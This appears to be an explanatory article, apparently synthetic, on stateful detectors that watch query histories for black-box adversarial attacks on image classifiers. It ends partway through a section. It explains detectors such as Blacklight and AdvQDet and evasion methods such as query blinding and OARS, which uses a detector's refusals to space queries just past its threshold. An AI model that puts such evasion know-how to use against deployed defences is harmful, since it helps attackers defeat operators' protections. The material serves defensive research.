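# Detecting black-box attackers from their whole query history

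## How a black-box attack works and why it needs many queries

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Many companies run such models on their own servers and sell access, so a customer can upload a picture and get back a label but can't see the model itself. An attacker with only this access can still find a picture that fools the model, usually by sending hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of a picture and watching how the answers change.

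A defender who keeps a history of queries can look for an attack in the whole series, even though each picture may look harmless by itself. Whether this works depends first on whether attackers have to send so many related queries, which depends on how the attacks run.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1, and a norm expresses the difference between two such lists as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall size of the change and is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

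The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits allow quite different changes to an image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 or an ℓ2 change of 5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use as a standard test. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values. Shifting every value by 0.05 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 change of about 19, nearly four times the ℓ2 limit.

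An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it output one particular wrong label, which is harder.

A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers to queries, whereas a white-box attacker has access to its inner workings. Some services answer with scores, which give a probability for every possible label, and others return only the label. Scores are far more useful to the attacker because they reveal tiny shifts in the model's confidence long before the label changes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, using a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million with labels only.

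### Three steps, repeated

Most of these attacks run in a loop. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop into three steps: estimate a direction, move in that direction, and locate the decision boundary, which is the surface where the model's answer switches from one label to another.

The direction is the hard part. An attacker who had the model could compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture moves the score fastest. An attacker without the model has to estimate it from answers. The method that Ilyas and colleagues used for this goes by the name NES, for natural evolution strategies, and its estimate is

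$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, F(x + \sigma\delta_i)$$

Here $x$ is the current picture, and $\delta_i$ is random noise, with one number for every value in the picture. The small number $\sigma$ scales the noise. $F$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability that the model gives to the target label. The attacker makes $n$ noisy copies of the picture and must send each one to the model, so one estimate takes $n$ queries. The result, $\hat{g}$, is the estimated gradient.

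The attacker tests each noise pattern twice, once added to the picture and once subtracted. If the target label gets a probability of 0.012 with the pattern added and 0.008 with it subtracted, the pattern gets a positive weight in the weighted sum of patterns. A pattern that makes no difference cancels out. After enough pairs, the sum points roughly in the direction of the true gradient, and a better estimate takes more queries.

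Taking the step is simpler than making the estimate. The attacker moves every value in the picture up or down by a small fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and then clips any value outside the budget back to the limit. The new picture becomes $x$, and the attacker estimates again.

An attacker who sees scores can repeat those two steps and skip the third, but one who sees only labels has to work near the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) presents an attack designed for that case. Far from the boundary, every noisy copy gets the same label and the attacker learns nothing. Close to it, copies fall on both sides, and the attacker can again approximate the gradient by averaging the noise patterns, with a plus sign for those on one side and a minus sign for those on the other.

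To reach the decision boundary, the attacker starts from a picture that the model already puts in the wrong class and blends it with the original. A binary search finds the blend at which the label flips by testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the flip, and repeating. From that point the attacker estimates a direction, chooses a step size, moves, and searches for the boundary again. Each round brings the picture closer to the original while the label stays wrong.

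### Searching at random instead

While an attacker is using queries to estimate a gradient, the adversarial example does not improve. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) plotted the size of the perturbation against the number of queries for several label-only attacks and found long flat stretches during gradient estimation. Their own attack, SurFree, does not estimate gradients. The attacker holds a wrongly labelled picture near the boundary, draws a random direction, and tests a few points on an arc that bends from that picture towards the original, on one side and then the other. If one of these points still gets the wrong label, it becomes the new, closer adversarial example, and the attacker refines it with a binary search. Otherwise, the attacker draws another direction.

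Square, the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, also uses scores and is even simpler. The attacker first covers the picture with thin vertical stripes of random colour, as strong as the budget allows. The ℓ2 version starts from a grid of tiles instead. The attacker then changes a square patch at a random position and sends the picture to the model, repeating this many times. Each change is kept if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the other labels, and undone otherwise. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule.

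Li and colleagues ran these attacks against undefended models, using 100 randomly chosen pictures per dataset and a cap of 100,000 queries. The averages below include the older Boundary Attack, in which the attacker moves along the boundary in small random steps and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. CIFAR-10 is a collection of pictures 32 pixels on a side.

| Attack | Answers used | Goal | Norm | Average queries, ImageNet | Average queries, CIFAR-10 |
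|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | targeted | ℓ∞ | 14,324 | 707 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 13,237 | 1,246 |
| Boundary | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 6,468 | 605 |
| SurFree | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 645 | 167 |
| Square | scores | untargeted | ℓ2 | 346 | 390 |

On ImageNet, the slowest attack in the table needs about forty times as many queries as the fastest. Some of that gap arises because NES and HopSkipJump had the harder, targeted task. The fairest comparison is between Boundary and SurFree, which have the same goal, use the same norm and get the same kind of answer from the model. SurFree, the newer of the two, needs a tenth as many queries as Boundary.

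Square needs fewer than 346 queries in some settings. With the looser ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a median of 11 queries against ResNet-50 and 1 against VGG-16, both image classifiers. A median of 1 means that the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures that fooled VGG-16. The averages were higher, at 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16, because a minority of pictures took many more queries.

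Attackers had good reasons to use fewer queries even before anyone monitored their query histories. Ilyas and colleagues noted that one commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. An attack of 346 queries would have fitted within the free allowance. Maho and colleagues trace the same decline in queries for label-only attacks on ImageNet, from around a million per picture in one of the first papers to tens of thousands, then a few thousand, then several hundred with their own method.

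### The trail, and the attack that leaves none

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) expresses both gradient estimation and random search in terms of one quantity, the model's answer at a slightly changed input minus its answer at the original input. The attacker learns from this difference only if they know what changed between the two pictures and little else did. For example, comparing the model's answers for a picture of a dog and a picture of a bus doesn't show the attacker how to alter the dog picture.

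The first reason to watch query histories is that a black-box attack searches by comparing answers to related inputs, so it leaves a trail of related queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes the relation between queries in terms of distance. Successive queries tend to lie close together because each round changes the picture only a little, and because an attacker who sees only labels has to sample many points around the current picture to learn which way to move. A stateful detector stores past queries and looks for this closeness when it judges new ones.

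Transfer attacks are a large exception to the need for many queries. A picture that fools one model has a fair chance of fooling another that does the same job. An attacker can therefore train or download a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it in private, and send only the finished picture to the real target. This takes one query, so it leaves no series of queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner concede that monitoring queries cannot, by definition, detect such an attack. They propose pairing monitoring with a separate defence that trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models.

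Researchers have developed many transfer attacks. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 30 of them, along with 29 query-based attacks, in *BlackboxBench*, a software collection for comparing black-box attacks. Transfer attacks are unreliable because their success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Ilyas and colleagues point out that transfer often fails when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

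Attackers can also combine the two approaches. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which the attacker transfers some of the information from a surrogate model and queries the target only for the rest. This reduces the number of queries but still leaves a query history.

Known attacks that search send similar pictures, but nobody has proved that every possible search must do so. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on how many queries an attacker needs, not on how similar those queries must be.

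The perturbation budget does not force an attacker's queries to be alike. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) stresses that only the final picture has to stay within the budget, and the attacker may send anything along the way. The search does require the answers to remain comparable, but an attacker may be able to keep them comparable while making the pictures look less similar. Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), from *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), exploits this freedom by using a detector's rejections to learn which queries pass.

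### How researchers keep score

Tests of detectors commonly use four measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of target inputs for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example. Without a defence, all five attacks in the table reached 99 or 100 per cent on ImageNet. When an attacker can repeat an attack from new random starting points, Ali and colleagues add up the successes from all the runs, so more attempts can raise the rate but not lower it.

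The hit rate is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags. An attack can still succeed despite a high hit rate if the detector only refuses to answer flagged queries and lets the attacker continue. With a hit rate of 98 per cent, an attack of 700 queries still collects 14 answers, which is more than the median of 11 queries that Square needed against ResNet-50.

The false positive rate is the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags, and it limits how strict a defender can be. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the classifier's own training pictures, sent in random order, would trigger an alarm, and they warned that a real service might need a lower rate. At a million ordinary queries a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce a thousand false alarms daily.

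Time to detection is the number of attack queries sent before the first one is flagged. It has to be compared with the number of queries the attack needs. A detector that raises its first alarm after twenty queries would catch an average NES attack on ImageNet before it had sent 1 per cent of its queries, but at least half of the successful Square attacks on ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ budget would already have finished.

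## Judging one query, its closest match, or the whole sequence

Some detectors base each decision on the current query alone. Others compare it with the most similar stored query, and a few combine information from many queries.

Detectors that look at one input at a time usually check whether a picture differs from normal data. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier work on adversarial examples assumed this approach, and that detecting them this way had proved difficult. In their 2019 paper, they argued for keeping a history of queries instead.

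A closest-match detector does keep a history. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, state the rule formally, and it amounts to flagging a query $x_t$ when

$$\max_{x_k \in Q}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x_t), E(x_k)\big) > \mu$$

$Q$ is the set of stored queries, $E$ is the function that turns a picture into a short description, and $\mu$ is the threshold. $Q$ may hold a million queries, but the rule uses only the highest similarity, so it is still a per-query rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. A query with a similarity of 0.91 to one stored picture and almost none to the rest sets off the alarm, while a query with a similarity of 0.89 to each of 300 stored pictures passes. This is Li and colleagues' main criticism of earlier detectors. Their own method, query provenance analysis, links queries in a graph so that it can use more of the history.

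A sequence-level detector bases its decision on many queries together, for example by adding up their similarities. It can also use signals other than similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier method, boundary detection, that checks whether the model gives nearly equal probabilities to its top two labels. This happens close to the decision boundary, where many attacks search. Each check uses only one picture, but the detector flags an account only after a large number of such queries, since honest users also send pictures that are hard to classify.

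### The parts of a stateful detector

Feng and colleagues break a stateful detector into four parts that sit in front of the classifier. The feature extractor turns each incoming picture into a short description. The query store holds the descriptions of past queries. The similarity procedure scores the new description against the stored ones, and the system adds the new description to the store. The fourth part is the action the detector takes if the score passes the threshold, such as refusing to answer. Otherwise the picture goes on to the classifier.

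The feature extractor is the hardest part to design. Comparing raw pixels doesn't work well, because a harmless-looking edit can produce a large pixel distance. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture brightens it only slightly, but Chen and colleagues calculate that it gives an ℓ2 change of 2.77. Small rotations and shifts can also produce large distances. Comparing raw pixels is slow, too. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) took 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one ImageNet picture with a million stored ones.

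Blacklight uses hashes of small pixel segments. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to change little when a picture changes little. AdvQDet uses a large neural network.

| Detector | Feature extractor | Number that the rule compares with a threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | small neural network | average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries | ban the account |
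| Blacklight, 2022 | hashes of pixel segments | most hashes shared with any one stored query | refuse to answer |
| PIHA, 2023 | perceptual hash | distance to the closest stored hash | refuse to answer |
| AdvQDet, 2024 | tuned CLIP image encoder | highest similarity to any stored query | return the earlier answer |

The 2019 detector keeps a separate store for each account, while the other three use one store for all users.

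### Blacklight: counting shared hashes

A secure hash function such as SHA-3 turns a piece of data into a number. The same data always gives the same number, but even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. Hashing a whole picture would therefore catch only exact repeats. Blacklight avoids this by rounding the pixel values and then hashing many small pieces of the picture.

The rounding step is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{(x + \text{salt}) \bmod 255}{q} \right\rfloor$$

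where $x$ is a pixel value between 0 and 255 and $q$ is 50 by default, so each value falls into one of six levels. The salt is a secret random picture that the defender adds so that an attacker can't tell where one level ends and the next begins.

Blacklight then lays the rounded values out in a single line and slides a window along it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values that moves one place at a time gives 3,053 overlapping segments. Blacklight hashes each segment and keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Two similar pictures share most of their segments and therefore most of their hashes, so their 50 highest hashes tend to be the same. Blacklight flags a new query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match the fingerprint of any single stored query.

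By default, the noise in an NES attack has a typical size of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one pixel level out of 255. Noise that small rarely changes what a value rounds to. By a rough calculation, about nine in ten segments of 20 values stay the same, but almost none would if every value moved by the full perturbation budget of 0.05. Blacklight therefore depends on small steps between queries to detect an attack.

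Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, an earlier version of the paper, derive an upper bound on the probability that Blacklight flags a pair of pictures:

$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}$$

$N$ is the number of hashes per picture before selection, $D$ is the number that differ between the two pictures, $S$ is the fingerprint size of 50, and $T$ is the threshold of 25. The formula gives the chance that a random draw of 50 hashes from one picture includes more than 25 that the other picture also has, and this chance bounds the flagging rate. The bound is about 0.1 per cent for two CIFAR-10 pictures that share 30 per cent of their hashes, and above 99 per cent for two that share 70 per cent. In experiments the real flagging rate stayed close to the bound, so the rule rarely flags pictures that are only moderately alike and almost always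 flags those that are very alike.

The 2022 paper tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four image datasets, using 1,000 runs for each combination, or 500 on ImageNet. Each run could send up to 100,000 queries and continue after a refusal. Blacklight detected every attack, letting through an average of 2 to 8 queries before the first detection, or 18 to 42 for the Boundary attack. It flagged more than 96 per cent of the queries from the other seven attacks, and about 64 per cent of Boundary's on three of the datasets. No attack succeeded while Blacklight was refusing flagged queries, and it flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of distinct ordinary test pictures.

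Some of those zeros are stronger evidence for Blacklight than others. The label-only version of NES succeeded in only 1 per cent of undefended runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so stopping it there shows very little. The HopSkipJump result on ImageNet is more convincing because Blacklight cut the attack's success rate from 99 per cent to zero.

None of these attacks tried to avoid detection. Blacklight's designers also tested several evasive attacks and stopped most of them, but warned that a future attack without highly similar queries would get past it. OARS got past it a year later.

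### PIHA and AdvQDet: better ways to recognise a picture

PIHA keeps the closest-match rule but changes the feature extractor. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths the picture to remove fine detail, converts it to a format that separates brightness from colour, and divides it into blocks. It then computes a hash from local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their hashes differ.

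A perceptual hash can recognise a picture after larger edits than Blacklight can handle, but it may also match different pictures that look alike. Before settling on Blacklight's design, Li, Shan and colleagues tried dhash, a simpler perceptual hash than PIHA's. It falsely flagged more than 10 per cent of ordinary Flickr photographs and 67 per cent of video frames.

AdvQDet starts from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, and AdvQDet compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained 20 small extra inputs, called prompt tokens, that steer its output. The training makes the lists for two edited copies of the same picture more similar and those for different pictures less similar. It then does the same with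 adversarial versions of the copies, so that small malicious changes are less likely to disguise a picture. The detector flags a similarity above 0.9, or above 0.95 for low-resolution pictures.

In 2024 they tested all three closest-match detectors with seven attacks on five datasets, using 1,000 pictures for each of the two low-resolution datasets and 100 for each of the other three. The figures below are averages over all 35 combinations of attack and dataset.

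| Detector | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks caught within 5 queries | Average queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIHA | 5% | 39% | 51.03 |
| Blacklight | 1% | 50% | 27.12 |
| AdvQDet | 0% | 99% | 2.66 |

The five-query limit understates Blacklight's performance. Blacklight caught almost none of the SurFree attacks within five queries, but it caught them after 8 to 11 on average, long before they could finish. On ImageNet, SurFree needed about 535 queries without a defence. AdvQDet's advantage was more meaningful against the Boundary attack on larger pictures, where Blacklight took between 238 and 297 queries on average to raise an alarm and 3 to 15 per cent of attacks succeeded. PIHA was weakest against Square, which succeeded on 30 per cent of ImageNet pictures. AdvQDet stopped every attack on every dataset in its designers' test, and Ali and colleagues retested it in 2026.

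### A borderline case: averaging over fifty neighbours

The 2019 detector uses a small neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it by minimising

$$\|e_i - e_p\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|_2^2\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between a picture and an edited copy of it, such as a rotated or brightened one, so training pulls the two together. The second term penalises two different pictures only when they are closer than a margin $m$.

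For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the query. If the average is below the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The system then clears the account's history and bans the user.

The original test ran two targeted, label-only attacks, NES and Boundary, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Both succeeded every time. NES averaged 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, while Boundary averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms. If the attacker loses an account at every alarm, even Boundary uses up nearly 300 accounts for one image.

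Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries. The rule needs 50 stored pictures, so it can flag the 51st query at the earliest, and the detector was catching the attacks at almost every opportunity. Li, Shan and colleagues later tested the 2019 detector against attackers who switched accounts after each ban. They found that it flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of attack queries and did not reduce the attacks' success. One alarm in 51 queries is about 2 per cent, so the low rate came mostly from the waiting period and the clearing of the history, not from a failure to recognise the attack.

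Researchers disagree about how to classify this detector. Chen and colleagues call it a scheme based on the query sequence, whereas Li and colleagues group it with those that compare individual queries. Both descriptions have some merit. The score uses 50 past queries, but it averages their distances, and an average doesn't build up as a sum does. An average also can't be smaller than the smallest distance, so if no stored picture lies within the threshold, the score can't fall below the threshold, however many moderately similar pictures the attacker has sent.

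Using 50 neighbours still helps, because it allows a looser threshold. An ordinary picture may have one close neighbour in the history but will rarely have 50. When Chen and colleagues held the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent and increased the number of neighbours, the threshold distance rose sharply until about 50 and then levelled off, so they chose 50. A test based on 50 neighbours can therefore detect a group of queries that are too far apart for a test based on one neighbour to flag.

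The detector is best seen as a per-query rule that gains some detection power from the sequence. Each account can send 50 queries before the detector can raise an alarm, and the fastest Square attacks finish in well under 50.

### Three hard cases

If a user sends exactly the same picture twice, a closest-match detector flags the second copy, while the 2019 detector ignores it. An exact repeat is poor evidence of an attack, because the sender learns nothing new if the model always gives the same answer to the same picture. Exact repeats are also common in ordinary use. Li, Shan and colleagues collected 80,000 Flickr pictures for each of 20 search terms, found an average of 1,036 exact duplicates per term, and removed them before measuring false positives. Blacklight flagged 0.37 per cent of the remaining pictures, but counting the duplicates would raise the figure to about 1.7 per cent.

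A burst of near-duplicates is harder to judge. Frames from a fixed security camera can be as similar as the queries in an attack, and there may be thousands of them. Blacklight flagged 1.74 per cent of frames from a collection of YouTube videos after its designers had removed 33,227 identical frames from a total of 587,137. With those included, the rate would be about 7 per cent. A sequence-level detector that only adds up similarities does not solve this, because the camera frames would also produce a very high total.

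Lee and colleagues propose looking at the model's answers as well. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers and a camera does not, so they expect scores to be related over time in an attack but independent across camera frames. Their detector first finds groups of similar queries and then checks for this relation. Its false positive rate was at most 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for another leading detector. Their assumption about cameras is doubtful, however, because when a car drives slowly across the view, the scores will probably drift smoothly from frame to frame even without an attacker.

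Suppose someone sends 500 queries, each sharing 20 of its 50 hashes with an earlier one. Such a run would be extremely unusual, since queries had very few hashes in common in the Blacklight designers' sample of 1,000 ordinary pictures. Blacklight would still flag none of them, because 20 is below its threshold of 25, which stays the same however many such queries arrive.

The defender could lower the threshold to 15, which would catch all 500. But on CIFAR-10 this raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.0 to 0.74 per cent, or about one ordinary query in 135, and an attacker could respond by keeping each query to 14 matches. A sequence-level detector can instead count the queries that cross the lower threshold without flagging any of them individually. An ordinary picture may occasionally cross it by chance, but a user who sends hundreds of such queries in a row is probably either running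 an attack or uploading a video.

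## How attackers keep each query below the threshold, and what it costs them

To keep every query below the threshold, an attacker first has to find out how different the queries need to be, because they can't see the threshold or how the detector compares pictures. Early evasive attacks changed every query at random and relied on chance to make the queries different enough, whereas OARS measures how different they need to be.

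### Disguising queries at random

Chen and colleagues proposed query blinding in the same 2019 paper as their detector. The attacker sends the model an edited copy of a picture instead of the original, perhaps rotated by a few degrees or slightly brighter, and treats the answer as an estimate of the answer for the original. Each query gets a new random edit, which makes the queries less alike. The classifier should still give roughly the same answer, because such small edits don't change what the picture shows.

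A rough output is enough to recognise a dog but not to estimate a gradient. Suppose that adding a noise pattern raises the target label's probability from 0.300 to 0.304, while a random rotation shifts it by about 0.05 either way. The difference between two rotated copies then varies by about 0.07 because of the rotations alone. The attacker could average this variation away, but would need about 300 pairs of queries for each noise pattern just to reduce the error to 0.004, the size of the effect being measured. Each extra query also gives the detector another chance to catch the attack.

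Chen and colleagues tried eight kinds of edit with the label-only version of NES, which always succeeded without them. With brightness changes, the most effective edit, the attack succeeded in 55 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 7 per cent with rotations, 4 per cent with shifts and at most 1 per cent with added random noise.

The successful brightness attacks set off 264 alarms on average, far fewer than unmodified NES, because they made about 24 times fewer queries. Chen and colleagues had also cut the number of samples behind each probability estimate from 50 to 2, which accounts for almost all of the drop in queries. The brightness edits hid nothing from the detector, which still flagged one query in 51, its maximum rate.

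Chen and colleagues got better results with a learned disguise, a neural network trained to produce versions of a picture that were far apart but kept the same label. With it, NES succeeded in 76 per cent of runs and set off one alarm for every 138 queries, so some of its queries were evading detection. The attacker would still use up an average of 97 accounts.

Blinding harmed the Boundary attack more than NES. Brightness changes cut the Boundary attack's success rate from 100 to 2 per cent. It adjusts its step size according to earlier answers, and the edits distorted those answers, so the steps shrank too quickly and the attack stalled before the picture was close enough to the original.

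Blacklight's designers ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 in 2020, with 20 runs for each combination of attack and edit. With small shifts, NES still succeeded in every run, but random noise with a typical size of 0.01 stopped it completely. Blacklight flagged every successful run. In 2023, Feng and colleagues combined random rotations, shifts and zooms, and ended each run at the first refusal. Against Blacklight and PIHA, five of their six attacks succeeded on no more than 2 per cent of pictures. Square succeeded on up to 35 per cent, but its successful runs took only about two queries, which gave the detector little history to compare.

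An attacker who knows how Blacklight works can alter every hash by changing one pixel per segment by a large enough amount. Blacklight's designers dismissed this kind of attack as impractical because the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries, or after 533 if the attacker allowed up to 25 matching hashes. This is a weak reason, since only the final image has to stay within the budget. In 2026, Lee and colleagues added changes of this kind to the Boundary attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings.

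### Using refusals to find the right spacing

OARS does not require knowledge of the detector's design. The detector refuses queries that are too close to earlier ones, so after seeing enough refusals and answers, the attacker can find the smallest spacing that passes.

Suppose a picture is a single number, and the detector refuses any query within 1.7 of a stored one. The attacker, who does not know this figure, sends 100 and then 108. The model answers both, so a gap of 8 is wide enough. The attacker moves to a fresh area for each further test so that old queries don't interfere. A gap of 4 passes at 200, and a gap of 2 passes at 300. The detector refuses a gap of 1 at 400 and a gap of 1.5 at 500. After ten queries, the attacker knows that the limit lies between 1.5 and 2, and uses a gap of 2 from then on.

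Some queries will still land too close to an old one. An attacker working at 600 might try 602, which the detector will refuse if 603 is already in the store. The attacker then tries 598 instead. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates at random and keeping only those that pass a test.

With real pictures the limit is less sharp, because some noisy copies pass and others fail at the same noise level. The attacker therefore sends a small batch at each level and checks what share the detector refuses. The method assumes that this share falls as the noise grows. The attacker must also be able to tell a refusal from an answer, which a defender may try to prevent.

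An attacker can fit far more well-separated queries into the space of pictures than onto a number line. Two random noise patterns over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two noisy copies lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the original. Noise strong enough to separate a copy from the original will therefore usually separate the copies from each other too.

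The same idea applies to the other parts of an attack. The attacker looks for the smallest step that avoids detection, and ends the binary search for the decision boundary when the next two queries would be too close together. The Square attack doesn't estimate a gradient, so the attacker changes several squares at once and looks for the smallest number of squares that avoids detection.

OARS and query blinding both make queries less alike, but only blinding adds a change that the attacker cannot use. When blinding rotates a query at random, the rotation affects the model's answer, and the gradient formula cannot remove that effect. In OARS, the larger change is the noise pattern, which the attacker knows exactly and weights in the gradient sum, so the answer remains informative.

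### The 2023 results

Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks, using 100 pictures per dataset and at most 100,000 queries per picture. One of the attacks, QEBA, is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its noise from a smaller set of patterns. The table gives success rates against Blacklight.

| Attack | Standard attack, CIFAR-10 | Replacing refused queries only, CIFAR-10 | Full OARS, CIFAR-10 | Average queries with OARS, CIFAR-10 | Full OARS, ImageNet |
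|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 | 100% |
| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% | 218 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 | 50% |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 | 50% |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 | 93% |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, OARS raised the attack success rate from zero to between 81 and 99 per cent. A repeat with 1,000 pictures gave 83 to 99 per cent. PIHA did no better than Blacklight overall, and between 67 and 99 per cent of attacks against it succeeded on CIFAR-10.

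The standard attacks in this comparison stopped at the first refusal, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. A fairer baseline is an attacker who replaces refused queries but never measures the spacing. With NES, Square, HopSkipJump and QEBA, that attacker still failed every time, so the whole improvement came from measuring the spacing. With SurFree, measuring the spacing raised the success rate by only two percentage points.

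The extra queries were cheap. NES took about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of that attack. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. These figures include the queries used to measure the spacing. They exclude about 1,000 queries that Feng and colleagues used to choose a range of spacings to search, which an attacker would pay for only once per dataset.

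### Why stricter settings did not stop it

A defender can respond by making the detector refuse more queries. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, the share of hashes that may differ before two pictures count as unrelated, from 0.5 to 0.7. Two pictures then needed only 15 matching hashes out of 50 to count as related, down from 25. The false positive rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent on about a million small pictures, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues also plotted the distances between attack queries at three thresholds, and the distances grew with the threshold because the attacker measured the new limit and moved the queries further apart.

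The same change can look much better when tested against fixed attacks. Blacklight's designers had earlier tried lowering the requirement to 15 hashes when the attacker had a perturbation budget of 0.2, four times the usual one. Detection of the Boundary attack, which could not adapt to the stricter rule in that test, rose from 40 to 95 per cent.

Changing how Blacklight represents an image did not help either. Feng and colleagues tried four other combinations of segment size and rounding while holding the false positive rate at 0.2 per cent, and every attack still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. They also replaced Blacklight's hashes with two well-known perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. NES with OARS succeeded 99 per cent of the time against PHash and 96 per cent against PDQ.

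Running Blacklight and PIHA together stopped all six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, but the same attacks succeeded between 63 and 95 per cent of the time when adapted with OARS. The attacker doesn't need to know that there are two detectors, because the response to a refusal from either is the same, which is to move the next query further away from earlier ones. The pair was barely better than the stricter detector alone. NES, for example, succeeded 83 per cent of the time against PIHA and 81 per cent against both. Running both also means that ordinary users can trigger a false alarm in either detector.

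Lee and colleagues reported a more successful change in 2026. They rounded pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does and added secret randomness to the rounding, which roughly doubled the noise OARS needed to avoid detection. HopSkipJump and Boundary with OARS then failed on all 20 CIFAR-10 pictures and all 20 ImageNet pictures. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because their version of OARS also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82 and 98 per cent with the same two attacks. The ImageNet result is better evidence because the attacks beat ordinary Blacklight on 35 and 55 per cent of pictures. However, the attacks were capped at 50,000 queries, and Boundary needed at least 30,000 without any defence, so a defence that only doubled the number of queries it needed would have counted as a complete success.

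The evidence for AdvQDet is stronger. Ali and colleagues ran Square with OARS against it and recorded no successes, and only the first 3 of 700 queries passed. To find a spacing that works, an attacker needs some queries to be answered and others refused. If the detector in the number-line example had refused every gap up to 50, the attacker would have learned nothing from testing gaps of 8, 4 and 2. Ali and colleagues attribute AdvQDet's result to its adversarially trained image encoder. Query provenance analysis and GWAD, the detector in *Mind the Gap* (2025), also resisted OARS in their designers' tests. However, Ali and colleagues later got past AdvQDet with a new attack similar to query blinding.

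### What wider spacing does to the search

Defenders can hope that even when queries pass, the extra distance between them will ruin the attack. Chen and colleagues argued in 2019 that an accurate gradient estimate needs queries close together. The reason is easiest to see with one number. An attacker who tests a point at distance $h$ on either side of $x$ estimates the slope of the score $F$ as

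$$\frac{F(x+h) - F(x-h)}{2h} = F'(x) + \frac{h^2}{6}F'''(x) + \dots$$

The first term on the right is the true slope. The second is an error because the score curves between the two test points, and it grows with the square of the distance between them.

Suppose the score is $\sin x$ and the attacker is at $x = 0$, where the true slope is 1. The estimate is then $\sin(h)/h$:

| Distance $h$ | Estimated slope |
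|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.19 |

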